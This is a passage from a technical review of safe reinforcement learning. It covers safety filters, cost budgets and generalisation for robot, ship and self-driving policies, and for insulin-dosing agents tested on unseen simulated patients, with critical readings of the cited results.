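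Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that barrier filters can create such resting points, as well as endless loops. They propose adjusting the filter and the underlying controller together. This method removed unwanted resting points in simulated obstacle avoidance, but it applies only to vehicles with simple linear dynamics.

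A robot that stands still during training also learns nothing about what lies beyond an obstacle. In *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2025) trained simulated robots among randomly placed pillars and L-shaped walls. A fixed predictive filter prevented all collisions, but in the two harder environments the robots using it reached the fewest goals of any method. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to the filter's short planning horizon and to its being designed only to avoid collisions.

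Their *dynamic safety shield* turns the strict distance limits into adjustable weights. At each step, the shield picks an action by balancing two aims: to stay close to the robot's proposal, and to stay away from the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. A second learning agent, the *supervisor*, adjusts the weights according to the situation. It receives a large penalty if the robot crashes or gets stuck. Otherwise its penalty is

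distance to the nearest obstacle × (size of the correction)²

A correction made 2 metres from the nearest obstacle is therefore penalised ten times as heavily as the same correction at 20 centimetres, which discourages the supervisor from intervening in open space.

The supervisor is not given the goal's location. When Dawood and colleagues added that information and a reward for reaching the goal, collisions increased. They attribute the increase to the larger number of situations the supervisor then had to explore.

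Each method's score was the ratio of goals reached to collisions over a million training steps. The dynamic shield scored highest in all three environments and had close to zero collisions, while some other methods had up to 200. Robots without a safety method reached the most goals but also crashed the most. Two Lagrangian methods reduced both the goals reached and the collisions.

The ratio of goals reached to collisions is a questionable measure of safety. Dawood and colleagues count zero collisions as one to avoid dividing by zero, so a robot that reaches 500 goals without crashing gets the same score, 500, as one that reaches 1,000 goals with two crashes. Scoring them equally may be reasonable if the collisions are with pillars, but not if they are with people.

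The robot's agent receives no penalty for collisions, only rewards for approaching and reaching goals. It may therefore depend on its shield as much as the model ship trained without penalties did, but Dawood and colleagues did not test it with the shield off.

### Constraints that favour standing still

A robot can also get stuck without a filter. Marzari and colleagues trained three kinds of agent:

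- An unconstrained PPO agent received no information about collisions.
- A second PPO agent lost 0.01 of reward for each collision.
- A Lagrangian agent had a cost budget of zero.

An unconstrained, a penalised and a Lagrangian agent each learned to drive a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, among fixed obstacles indoors, and to steer a water-monitoring boat through drift and sensor noise. All three usually reached their targets by the end of training but still had some collisions. The penalised and Lagrangian agents had far fewer collisions than the unconstrained one, but in the boat task they reached fewer targets. Marzari and colleagues remark that agents trained under strict constraints tend to prefer actions that keep them still. A budget of zero makes a Lagrangian agent especially prone to this.

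They then added a filter to the finished policies. To build it, they collected situations in which the agent had acted unsafely during training. A verification program searched around each one for others in which the trained network would also choose an unsafe action. The barrier function keeps the robot away from these unsafe regions as well as from the obstacles it detects.

In 100 simulated journeys per policy, the filter eliminated collisions and raised the success rate for all three kinds of agent. Some of the unsafe regions had no obstacles and were only places where the robot almost stopped. The filter apparently got the robot moving again by steering it out of them, which is the opposite of what happens at the pillar. But the robot cannot learn to navigate from the filter, and Marzari and colleagues attribute the rest of the journey to the policy.

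They also tested the three best Lagrangian policies on a real Turtlebot. Without the filter, the robot succeeded in 72.7% of journeys and collided in 24.9%. With the filter it always succeeded and never collided. But these averages come from ten journeys, and ten journeys without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in four. (If there were ten for each policy, the limit would be about one in ten.)

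### What a filter has to know

A filter can guarantee safety only for the vehicle and surroundings that its designers specified. The four main filters in these experiments need different information.

| Filter | About the vehicle | About its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Vaaler and colleagues: ship | How it responds to thrust, turning force and currents | Distances to obstacles, and the position, shape and velocity of other ships |
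| Choi and colleagues: aircraft | Limits on speed, acceleration and turning | Each neighbour's relative position, heading and speed, and whether it will cooperate |
| Dawood and colleagues: wheeled robot | How its speed and turning rate change its position | The nearest obstacle in each of four directions |
| Marzari and colleagues: Turtlebot and boat | Its position and how it moves, and where its policy acts unsafely | The positions of obstacles |

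Errors in a filter's model of the vehicle can be dangerous because the filter often acts at the last moment. Suppose a robot is driving at 2 metres per second and its filter assumes it can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The filter will let it come within half a metre of the limit before braking. On a wet floor where the robot brakes only half as hard, it needs a metre to stop and crosses the limit at about 1.4 metres per second, unless the filter adapts to the weaker braking.

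Choi and colleagues compared their method with another barrier filter, one that does not account for limits on acceleration. With four drones, neither method had near collisions. With eight, drones using the other filter came too close in 8.8% of the recorded data, while Choi and colleagues' method still had no near collisions. The policies also differed, so the filter may not be the only reason for the gap.

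Missing information about the surroundings also caused failures. When Vaaler and colleagues added moving ships to their simulation, a filter that used only the laser scanner could no longer prevent every collision. It succeeded once they gave it the other ships' positions and velocities. The ordinary PPO agent did not have this information, so Vaaler and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair.

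Even then, the filter assumed that other ships would hold a straight course at constant speed. Vaaler and colleagues tested this in simulations of the Trondheim fjord, with islands from terrain data and ships that followed recorded routes. In 300 runs, the agent with the filter collided three times. They traced one collision to a ship that was crossing at a safe distance and then turned towards the agent, which no longer had enough thrust to get away.

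A ship that travels at 1 metre per second and turns by 30 degrees is 5.2 metres from its predicted position ten seconds later, which is more than the filter's safety margin of 5 metres. The filter updates its prediction at every step, but this cannot help if the ship has no safe actions left. A wider margin would protect against more surprises but also close more routes. Among the densely packed islands, the ship sometimes got stuck because every way forward would have taken it closer than the minimum distance allowed.

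The mathematical guarantees also have gaps. Vaaler and colleagues' proof that their backup controller works covers only a simplified model of the ship, and they say that designers should check the controller against the full model. Their filter may also break its own distance limits if it cannot find a plan that respects them, since it would otherwise have no action to output. Choi and colleagues' guarantee covers two aircraft at a time and assumes that both will take their share of the avoiding action, although the paper also describes a stricter filter for neighbours that might not.

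Some filters learn how the vehicle moves from data instead of equations. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) applies this approach to robots that work from camera images, where it is hard to write down what counts as a safe state. According to the paper, a filter built from learned parts offers no formal guarantee, and a filter can also push a robot into situations unlike those in its training, where the policy may be unable to finish the task.

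## Driving policies on roads they were not trained on

A policy can avoid every hazard in its training environments and still fail in a new environment with the same kinds of hazard. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019) demonstrated this with two simple games. The same random generator produced the training and test levels, and the agents got one attempt at each test level, without further learning.

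### Lava in an unfamiliar place

The first game used a five-by-five grid with one goal and one lava square. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava, and 0 if it did neither within fifty steps. Kenton and colleagues treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe. In one version the agent saw the whole grid, and in a harder version it had to uncover the grid by moving.

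The agents learned to estimate the value of each action and took the one with the highest estimate. They could perform perfectly on the training levels and still enter the lava on unseen ones, even after training on 1,000 levels. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which 10,000 levels were enough for perfect results in similar grids of 25 squares.

Two changes reduced the catastrophes. The first was an *ensemble*, in which the agent averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks. In one unseen level, an agent using a single network would have stepped into the lava, but the average favoured a safe move. The second was a classifier trained on recorded catastrophes, which blocked any action it classified as fatal, much like a safety filter. With more than 100 training levels, the agent with the classifier solved fewer levels than the plain agent, possibly because the classifier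 also blocked safe moves.

The second game was a simplified version of CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin and must not fall into lava. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents at each of four training set sizes (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels). Combining the five agents helped slightly when they were trained on 10 levels and made no significant difference when they were trained on more.

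The researchers suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference. In the grid, the fatal action comes one step before the lava. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later, and it cannot save itself in mid-air.

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the agents could at least call for human help. Their warning signal combined the average of the five agents' value estimates with the disagreement among them. After training on 10 levels, disagreement helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, but a warning one step before the agent lands in the lava comes too late to help. Disagreement helped less at ten steps, or after training on more levels. Ten steps before a fall, the agent may not have jumped yet, so the outcome still depends on actions it has not chosen.

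Training an agent repeatedly on the same levels can mislead it. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that reusing training environments changes the dynamics that the agent in effect learns from. For instance, an agent that recognises a level by its first few squares can learn to predict where the lava is before seeing it, but this does not help on a new level.

### What a cost budget promises elsewhere

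A cost budget has a similar weakness, because it limits an average over the training roads. Suppose a policy crosses open junctions safely but crashes at every blind one, where a wall hides the traffic. If 1% of the training junctions are blind, the policy averages 0.01 crashes per junction and meets a budget of 0.01. In an old town where 40% of junctions are blind, it averages 0.4. If no training junctions were blind, the policy's training cost would be 0, and the constraint would not limit what it does at a blind junction.

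To apply the budget elsewhere, a designer has to assume some connection between the two places. It is enough to assume that the policy is equally safe on each kind of road in both places, and that no kind is more than k times as common in the new place as in training. Since costs cannot be negative, it follows that

expected cost on new roads ≤ k × expected cost on training roads

In the example, k is 40, which gives a limit of 0.4. If the new place has a kind of road that was not in the training data, no finite k is large enough.

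Testing a policy on roads kept out of training can replace part of this assumption. If the policy drives through 1,000 randomly chosen scenes from these roads without a collision, it probably collides in fewer than 0.3% of scenes from the same source. A test of this kind revealed the agents' failures in the lava games, but it would not show how a policy performs in a different town.

The policy may also become less safe on a familiar kind of road, even with the same layout, if other drivers behave differently or the sensor readings change. A change in the car itself, such as weaker brakes, is a separate problem. BAP-SRL was tested only at the junction where it had trained, and the tests covered none of these changes.

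### A forecast of the next violation

The lava games suggest that an agent needs to recognise danger well before the last step. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, gave driving agents a forecast of their next violation. They used an existing method called SRPL (Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning), which works as follows:

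1. The car drives through a scene, and the algorithm records the cost at every step.
2. The algorithm labels each step with the number of steps until the next violation, up to a maximum of 60.
3. It sorts these numbers into 30 bins, each two steps wide. The last bin also includes the steps with no violation in sight.
4. A separate network learns to predict the probability of each bin from the car's current state.
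5. The policy receives these 30 probabilities as extra inputs.

If the car is ten steps from hitting a parked truck, a good forecast puts most of the probability on the bin for 10 or 11 steps. The reward, the cost and the rule for updating the policy stay the same. The network calculates the forecast from the state that the policy already receives, so the only possible benefit is that the policy does not have to calculate the danger itself. *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had applied a related idea to a car that used a camera to stay between lane markings, and studied how well it generalised to new roads.

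Keswani and Bhattacharyya took 5,000 scenes for training and another 1,000 for testing from each of two collections of recorded traffic, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan. A simulator recreated the scenes with other vehicles that reacted to the car. The car received a cost of 2 for a collision and 2 for leaving the road.

They added the forecast to five algorithms: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CRPO, TRPO-PID and P3O. TRPO-PID is a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a standard feedback controller, and P3O adds a penalty when the cost exceeds the budget. Each agent trained for 3.84 million steps. The table shows the results on test scenes from the same dataset, first without the forecast and then with it.

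| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: reward | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 76 → 68 | 3.26 → 1.33 | 56 → 53 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 65 → 81 | 1.57 → 1.15 | 51 → 46 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52 → 82 | 2.49 → 5.17 | 42 → 48 |
| CRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 68 → 66 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 72 → 56 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 84 → 89 | 3.24 → 2.75 | 58 → 63 |

The forecast lowered the cost in seven of the ten comparisons, but only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. On nuPlan, it made CRPO worse on both measures and more than doubled the cost of TRPO-PID.

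Keswani and Bhattacharyya then ran zero-shot tests, in which agents trained on one dataset drove through scenes from the other. Success is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination.

| Algorithm | nuPlan to Waymo: cost | nuPlan to Waymo: success | Waymo to nuPlan: cost | Waymo to nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.12 → 2.63 | 76% → 72% | 2.13 → 0.86 | 79% → 83% |
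| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.49 → 1.45 | 75% → 60% | 2.85 → 1.61 | 65% → 49% |
| TRPO-PID | 2.95 → 5.43 | 42% → 69% | 9.70 → 3.25 | 56% → 65% |
| CRPO | 7.61 → 3.81 | 90% → 71% | 2.50 → 4.56 | 75% → 77% |
| P3O | 2.22 → 2.68 | 74% → 92% | 3.23 → 1.79 | 75% → 56% |

An agent with a low cost on the dataset it was trained on can have a high cost on another. TRPO-PID without the forecast, trained on Waymo, had the lowest cost of all ten agents on Waymo scenes, at 1.15, but its cost on nuPlan scenes was 9.70, the highest in either table.

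Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that the forecast improves generalisation, though not for every algorithm or measure. This seems to overstate the benefit. The forecast lowered the cost in six of these ten comparisons, but it improved both cost and success in only two, for CPO and TRPO-PID moving from Waymo to nuPlan. No algorithm improved on both measures when moving from nuPlan to Waymo.

They recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the forecast for safety-critical use because the forecast lowered its cost in every test. However, with the forecast, the policy reached its destination less often in both zero-shot tests. When the policy moved from nuPlan to Waymo, the forecast also raised the share of scenes in which the policy left the road from 24% to 40%. Total cost still fell, presumably because the policy spent fewer steps in violation.

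The reported effect sizes also warrant caution. For PPO-Lagrangian on Waymo scenes, success rose from 81% to 90%, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya report an effect size of 0.85, where anything above 0.5 counts as large. With 1,000 scenes, their formula gives at most about 0.3 for a rise of that size. It can reach 0.85 only if the calculation leaves out the scenes where the two agents had the same result.

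The choice of training roads had a clearer effect. On Waymo scenes, nine of the ten agents trained on nuPlan had a higher cost than their Waymo-trained counterparts. On nuPlan scenes, only five of the ten Waymo-trained agents had a higher cost than their nuPlan-trained counterparts. Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute this to the greater variety of the Waymo scenes, which have more vehicles, longer routes and more intersections. But the nuPlan scenes have nearly twice as many pedestrians, so they are not easier in every respect.

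### 1.6 billion kilometres with ordinary penalties

If variety matters this much, a designer might do better to skip the constraints and train on far more traffic. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. At Apple, they trained a driving policy with plain PPO in a fast simulator called Gigaflow, without a cost budget or recordings of human drivers. The agent learned through *self-play*, in which copies of the same policy controlled all the moving traffic, including cyclists and pedestrians.

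These are the main terms of the reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | 1 |
| Collision | −(0 to 3), minus a further 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Exceeding a limit on acceleration or jerk | −(0 to 0.1) |

Smaller reward terms encourage the agent to keep moving, stay in its lane and avoid reversing. The agent also receives a tiny penalty for each step, except while it is stationary. A car waiting behind a broken-down van therefore has no step penalty to avoid by ramming the van.

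Discounting can still make running a red light worth more to the agent than waiting. With the settings used here, waiting 60 seconds at a red light reduces the value of a goal just beyond it by 0.18, so an agent with a red-light penalty of 0.1 should drive through. Waiting 10 seconds reduces the value by only 0.03. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training, and found that the agents also waited at longer red lights in tests.

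Where the table gives a range, the simulator picks a random weight for each agent in each episode and gives the agent that weight as an input. The policy learns driving styles from reckless to cautious, and must handle other drivers whose styles it cannot see. After training, the designer can make the policy drive cautiously by setting the collision weight to 3. She can also try several weights on the finished policy and count the crashes, which removes some of the guesswork from choosing a penalty.

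The agents drove on eight town maps with 136 km of road in total, which the simulator stretched, sheared and flipped to make 128 versions. Up to 150 road users shared each world. Some of them occasionally could not see other vehicles, and others braked for no reason. The full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The algorithm discarded about 80% of this experience as too predictable to learn from.

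Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on several benchmarks without further training. For each benchmark, the comparison column gives the best result from a method designed or trained for it.

| Benchmark | Self-play policy | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA, public test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
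| Waymo scenes | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The CARLA results are weaker evidence about new roads than the nuPlan and Waymo results, because the policy was trained on eight CARLA maps and the CARLA tests differed from training mainly in their traffic. The nuPlan and Waymo maps were new to the policy, though each test on them lasted only 8 to 14 seconds.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions the policy had in 44,097 Waymo scenes. They attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic, such as swerving into the car, and 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision already in progress. They judged the remaining five avoidable and the policy's fault. Of 15 collisions on nuPlan, they blamed nine on faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four on pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two on other vehicles that ran red lights. They released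 videos of these collisions so others can check their judgments.

Five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes is a very low rate per scene, but the scenes total only 98 hours of driving, which works out to about one avoidable collision every 20 hours. The scenes may be harder than ordinary driving, though.

The paper's best-known figure, more than 3 million km between incidents, comes from the policy's own simulator rather than from these tests. Every driver in that simulator was a cautious copy of the same policy. For that measurement, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to its driver. They mention for reference that human drivers in the United States travel about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but those humans share the road with reckless drivers.

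These results show that agents can drive well on unfamiliar roads without a constraint, given enough varied practice. They do not show that penalties work better than constraints, because nobody ran a constrained algorithm at the same scale. The self-play agents had about 260,000 times as many training steps as Keswani and Bhattacharyya's agents, and they observed the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of a simulated laser scan. Their driving during training was also extremely unsafe. After 100 million steps they were still leaving their lanes and crashing in a test where several lanes merged into one, and they did not merge reliably until about 100 billion steps.

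### How many roads are enough

*MetaDrive* (2021), the simulator that Keswani and Bhattacharyya used, was designed to study generalisation. It can create an unlimited number of scenes by generating new ones or replaying recorded traffic, and it includes benchmark tasks for driving through unseen scenes and for safe exploration.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measures the effect of the number of training maps. The table shows results for self-play agents trained without human data. In these tests, the other traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

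| Training maps | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

Most of the improvement came before 1,000 maps. The small rise in at-fault collisions between 10,000 and 50,000 maps is within the reported uncertainty.

The number of maps is a poor measure of experience by itself. Ten maps were far too few in the later experiment, yet Gigaflow succeeded with eight. Each Gigaflow map covered a whole road network with 4 to 40 km of lanes, and agents drove between random points on it, so it probably offered much more variety than a map in the later experiment. Gigaflow also altered its maps, and its agents drove much further than those in earlier self-play experiments.

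*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow with open software called PufferDrive, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not perform as well as Gigaflow's. This suggests that the general method may not be enough, though it doesn't refute the original result. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked hard to remove rare simulator bugs, which would otherwise have caused many of the remaining accidents.

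Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in a single CARLA town, Town10HD, and tried to transfer it to others. They trained it partly in heavy rain and fog at night, with a dense safety reward and Lagrangian penalties. The policy explored less when it was uncertain. To adapt it to Town02, they trained it to keep its actions, attention to other road users and uncertainty similar in both towns. Its success rate in Town02 was 85.0%, compared with 80.3% and 72.1% for two simpler versions. In a zero-shot test in Town05, the policy succeeded every time.

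The Town05 result is hard to interpret. The policy succeeded in only 91.2% of drives in its home town, but Uddin and colleagues report no collisions, road departures or timeouts there, so it is unclear how the other drives failed. They also don't report how many drives the 100% is based on. They give the adapted policy an infraction score of 0.94 in Town02, but applying their formula to their infraction rates gives about 0.61. Until these figures are explained, they are weak evidence that training in one town is enough.

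### Drivers who behave differently

An agent trained by self-play learns to drive among copies of itself. If the copies adopt a convention that humans don't share, such as who goes first at a narrow gap, the agent may drive perfectly in its simulator but cause accidents on a real road. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies in the real world. It adds a reward for human-like driving, calculated by a large model of human traffic.

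Training among drivers with random styles partly protects the Gigaflow policy, since it cannot rely on others to cooperate. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also measured how closely the policy resembles recorded drivers on a Waymo benchmark. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best model trained on human data and 0.72 for the recorded drivers themselves. A policy in which nobody moves scores 0.50, only 0.22 below the recorded drivers.

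A small amount of human data can also reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8% for agents trained on 100 maps, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Agents trained on 1,000 maps without human data had a rate of 5.8%.

Driving can become dangerous even on a familiar road if traffic gets heavier or someone brakes suddenly. Techno-Science, a science news site, reports on a simulated highway car that considers several possible movements of nearby vehicles before choosing its own. Researchers trained its prediction module on 2,325 vehicle paths recorded by drones above German highways. The table compares the car's collision rate with those of other learning methods.

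| Test | New method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.1% | 0.7% to 2.7% |
| Traffic 50% denser | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Emergency braking | 1.0% | about 24% |

Results on the ordinary test barely indicated how badly the other methods would handle emergency braking. The new method did much better, but its collision rate also rose tenfold. According to Techno-Science, the system still has to learn to adapt to situations that were not in its original data.

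### Sensors that report something different

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested the effect of less accurate laser readings, keeping the roads and traffic the same. They added random noise to each reading in 500 Waymo scenes per noise level. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to over 10, even at fairly low noise levels, while the cost of CPO with the forecast stayed below 3 at every level.

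The forecast made the car's actions steadier when its sensor readings were noisy. It reduced the variation in CPO's actions by 3.5 percentage points when the noise was 1% of the sensor's 50-metre range, or half a metre, and by 79.7 points when it was 10%, or 5 metres. This is better evidence for the forecast than the zero-shot tests. It is not clear why the forecast helps, since the forecasting network presumably received the same noisy readings. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they tested only one simple kind of noise. Fog or a dirty sensor can distort many readings in the same direction, producing errors that do not average out.

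Replacing the sensor is a larger change. The Gigaflow policy receives a list of nearby objects, which a real car would first have to extract from camera images or laser scans. Its nuPlan and Waymo tests included errors from real perception systems, such as missing traffic lights and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their work largely leaves out perception, and that they cannot make claims about physical cars until someone transfers such a policy to one.

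*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a teacher by self-play, using a reimplementation of Gigaflow that sees the positions of objects. A student that sees only camera images then drives in the simulator and learns to copy what the teacher would do in each situation the student gets into. The student reached a driving score of 60 in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than self-play reinforcement learning directly from images. A further stage adapts the student's vision from simulated to real images, but the final driving tests also use a simulator, HUGSIM.

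## The same task with different physics

A wet road can leave the junctions, the traffic and the sensor readings unchanged and still make a safe policy dangerous. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a needs this distance to stop:

v² / 2a

At 10 metres per second, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared stops in 6.25 metres. If a wet road halves its braking to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres. With a policy trained on dry roads to brake 6.25 metres before an obstacle, the car would hit the obstacle at about 7.1 metres per second.

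Friction and mass are *hidden parameters*, because the car has no sensor for them and must infer them from how it moves. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, show that varying physics can worsen both safety and performance even when nothing is hidden. They trained six algorithms on Point robots, first with fixed physics and then with physics that changed in every episode. Although the robots received the new values as inputs, their total cost during training more than doubled, from 18.0 to 38.4, and their return fell from 25.9 to 16.5.

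### Learning about the brakes while driving

Adaptive shielding is a safety filter that updates its model of the robot as the robot moves. It relies on a *function encoder*, a set of neural networks g₁ to g_k that each predict the next state from the current state and action. The forecast is a weighted sum of their predictions:

b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + b_k g_k

Kwon and colleagues trained the networks on 1,000 recorded episodes and then froze them, so only the weights b change during a drive. The algorithm finds the weights that best fit the robot's recent movements by solving a small least-squares problem.

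Suppose that a single network predicts that the car will lose 0.8 metres per second of speed in a tenth of a second of hard braking. On a wet road, the car lost 0.38, 0.41 and 0.41 metres per second in the last three attempts. The weight that best fits these measurements is 0.5, so the filter's predictions now use half the usual braking. The policy also receives the weights as inputs, so it can drive differently without further training.

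The recent movements have to be informative, however. A car that has only cruised since the rain began has learned little about hard braking.

### From forecast errors to a safety margin

The filter uses *conformal prediction* to bound the error in its forecasts. Suppose it has recorded 100 forecast errors and needs a bound that the next error will exceed at most 2% of the time, the rate that Kwon and colleagues chose. It sorts the errors by size and takes the 99th smallest (101 × 0.98, rounded up) as the bound Γ. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has a 2 in 101 chance of exceeding Γ.

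A moving robot keeps entering new situations, so its errors don't arrive in random order. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as new errors come in.

The filter leaves the policy alone when the robot is far from danger. Otherwise, it does the following:

1. It samples several actions from the policy.
2. It forecasts the next state for each action.
3. It gives each action a score, which is the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle, minus the required distance, minus 2Γ.
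4. It picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the highest one.

The score subtracts Γ twice because the forecasts of the robot's position and the obstacle's position could each be wrong by that much. With a predicted distance of 0.5 metres, a required distance of 0.2 and a Γ of 0.1, the action scores 0.1 and is acceptable. If the floor becomes slippery and Γ rises to 0.2, the same action scores −0.1, and the filter rejects it. So the robot becomes more cautious when the filter predicts its movements badly.

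Kwon and colleagues usually look only one or two steps ahead, because errors build up over longer forecasts. That may be enough for a small, slow robot. A car at 10 metres per second covers 2 metres in two steps of a tenth of a second, but needs 12.5 metres to stop on the wet road. A filter for cars would have to look further ahead or include the stopping distance in the required distance.

### What the bound on average cost assumes

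The main theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps:

average cost per step ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that a forecast error exceeds Γ, and ε is the share of steps on which the filter has no action with a positive score. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0, at most 2% of steps are unsafe, or 20 in an episode of 1,000. That is close to the budget of 25 in the original Safety Gym experiments. If ε is 0.05, the limit rises to 69. The theorem does not limit ε, and when ε is 1 the bound allows every step to be unsafe.

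Weak brakes are likely to raise ε, because a car that enters a bend too fast may have no safe action left, even if it can predict the crash accurately.

The proof also makes these assumptions:

- Forecast errors stay within Γ at the promised rate, even though they don't arrive in random order.
- The robot's state includes the positions of the obstacles.
- The filter samples enough actions to find a safe one whenever one exists.
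- The episode lasts forever.

The last assumption makes it easy to miss that the filter applies no margin for the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects errors. Those steps don't affect an average over infinitely many steps, but they make up a tenth of a 1,000-step episode. They are also when the robot has the least information about a newly wet road.

### Results on unseen physics

Kwon and colleagues tested Point and Car robots on four Safety Gym tasks. In training, they multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In the tests, they used factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 (with an exception for damping in one task). For three of the tasks, they also added two hazards in the tests, changing the layout as well as the physics. The full method combined the filter with an extra training penalty for actions with a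 high predicted cost.

Kwon and colleagues report that the full method balanced high return and low cost well on all four tasks. CPO and Saute, a method that tracks the remaining budget, also had low costs but lower returns. The other algorithms varied widely between tasks. These rival methods had the advantage of receiving the true parameters, which the new method had to infer. However, Kwon and colleagues trained each method only three times, and they present the test results in a chart without exact figures.

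Their exact figures for training are less consistent. The full method had a lower cost than RCPO, a Lagrangian method, in seven of eight combinations of robot and task when the filter sampled 50 actions, but in only two when it sampled 20. Kwon and colleagues blame forecast errors and the randomness of the sampling. Even with 50 actions and a cost budget of zero, between 0.5% and 2.65% of steps were unsafe.

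The filter made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run. The largest increase for an episode was 1.8 seconds, or less than two milliseconds per step if the episode has 1,000 steps. The filter had to check actions on 7% to 29% of steps.

### Eight algorithms and nine unfamiliar patients

The clearest measurement of how well a constraint holds under new dynamics comes from medicine. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Some patients respond more strongly to insulin than others, just as some cars respond more strongly to the brake pedal, and the agent cannot observe this difference directly.

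The nine cohorts covered three age groups and three combinations of diabetes type and treatment. For each cohort, the researchers trained eight safe learning algorithms on one patient and tested them on nine others without further training. They measured *time in range*, the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

The first two columns of figures show time in range without a filter. The last three show how many percentage points a filter added in the tests.

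| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Filter: type 1 | Filter: type 2, pump | Filter: type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
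| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points. PCPO gained slightly, but it had performed so badly on its training patient that its score had little room to fall. The other seven met both of the researchers' safety targets (a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5) on the training patient but missed both on the unseen patients. The tests lasted seven simulated days and training episodes only one, which may explain part of the gap.

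The filter predicts each patient's glucose up to two hours ahead. Like adaptive shielding, it fits weights to recent observations. It then makes the policy less likely to choose an action that would take glucose out of range, using 80 instead of 70 as the lower limit to allow for errors.

Averaged over the three treatment groups, the filter restored 8.9 of the 10.1 points PPO-Lagrangian had lost, but only 3.5 of the 8.4 TRPO-Lagrangian had lost. Kwon, Lamp and Feng report an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 diabetes, but the average for all eight algorithms in their table is 4.5. In the group without pumps, the filter made glucose levels swing more for three algorithms, even though time in range improved.

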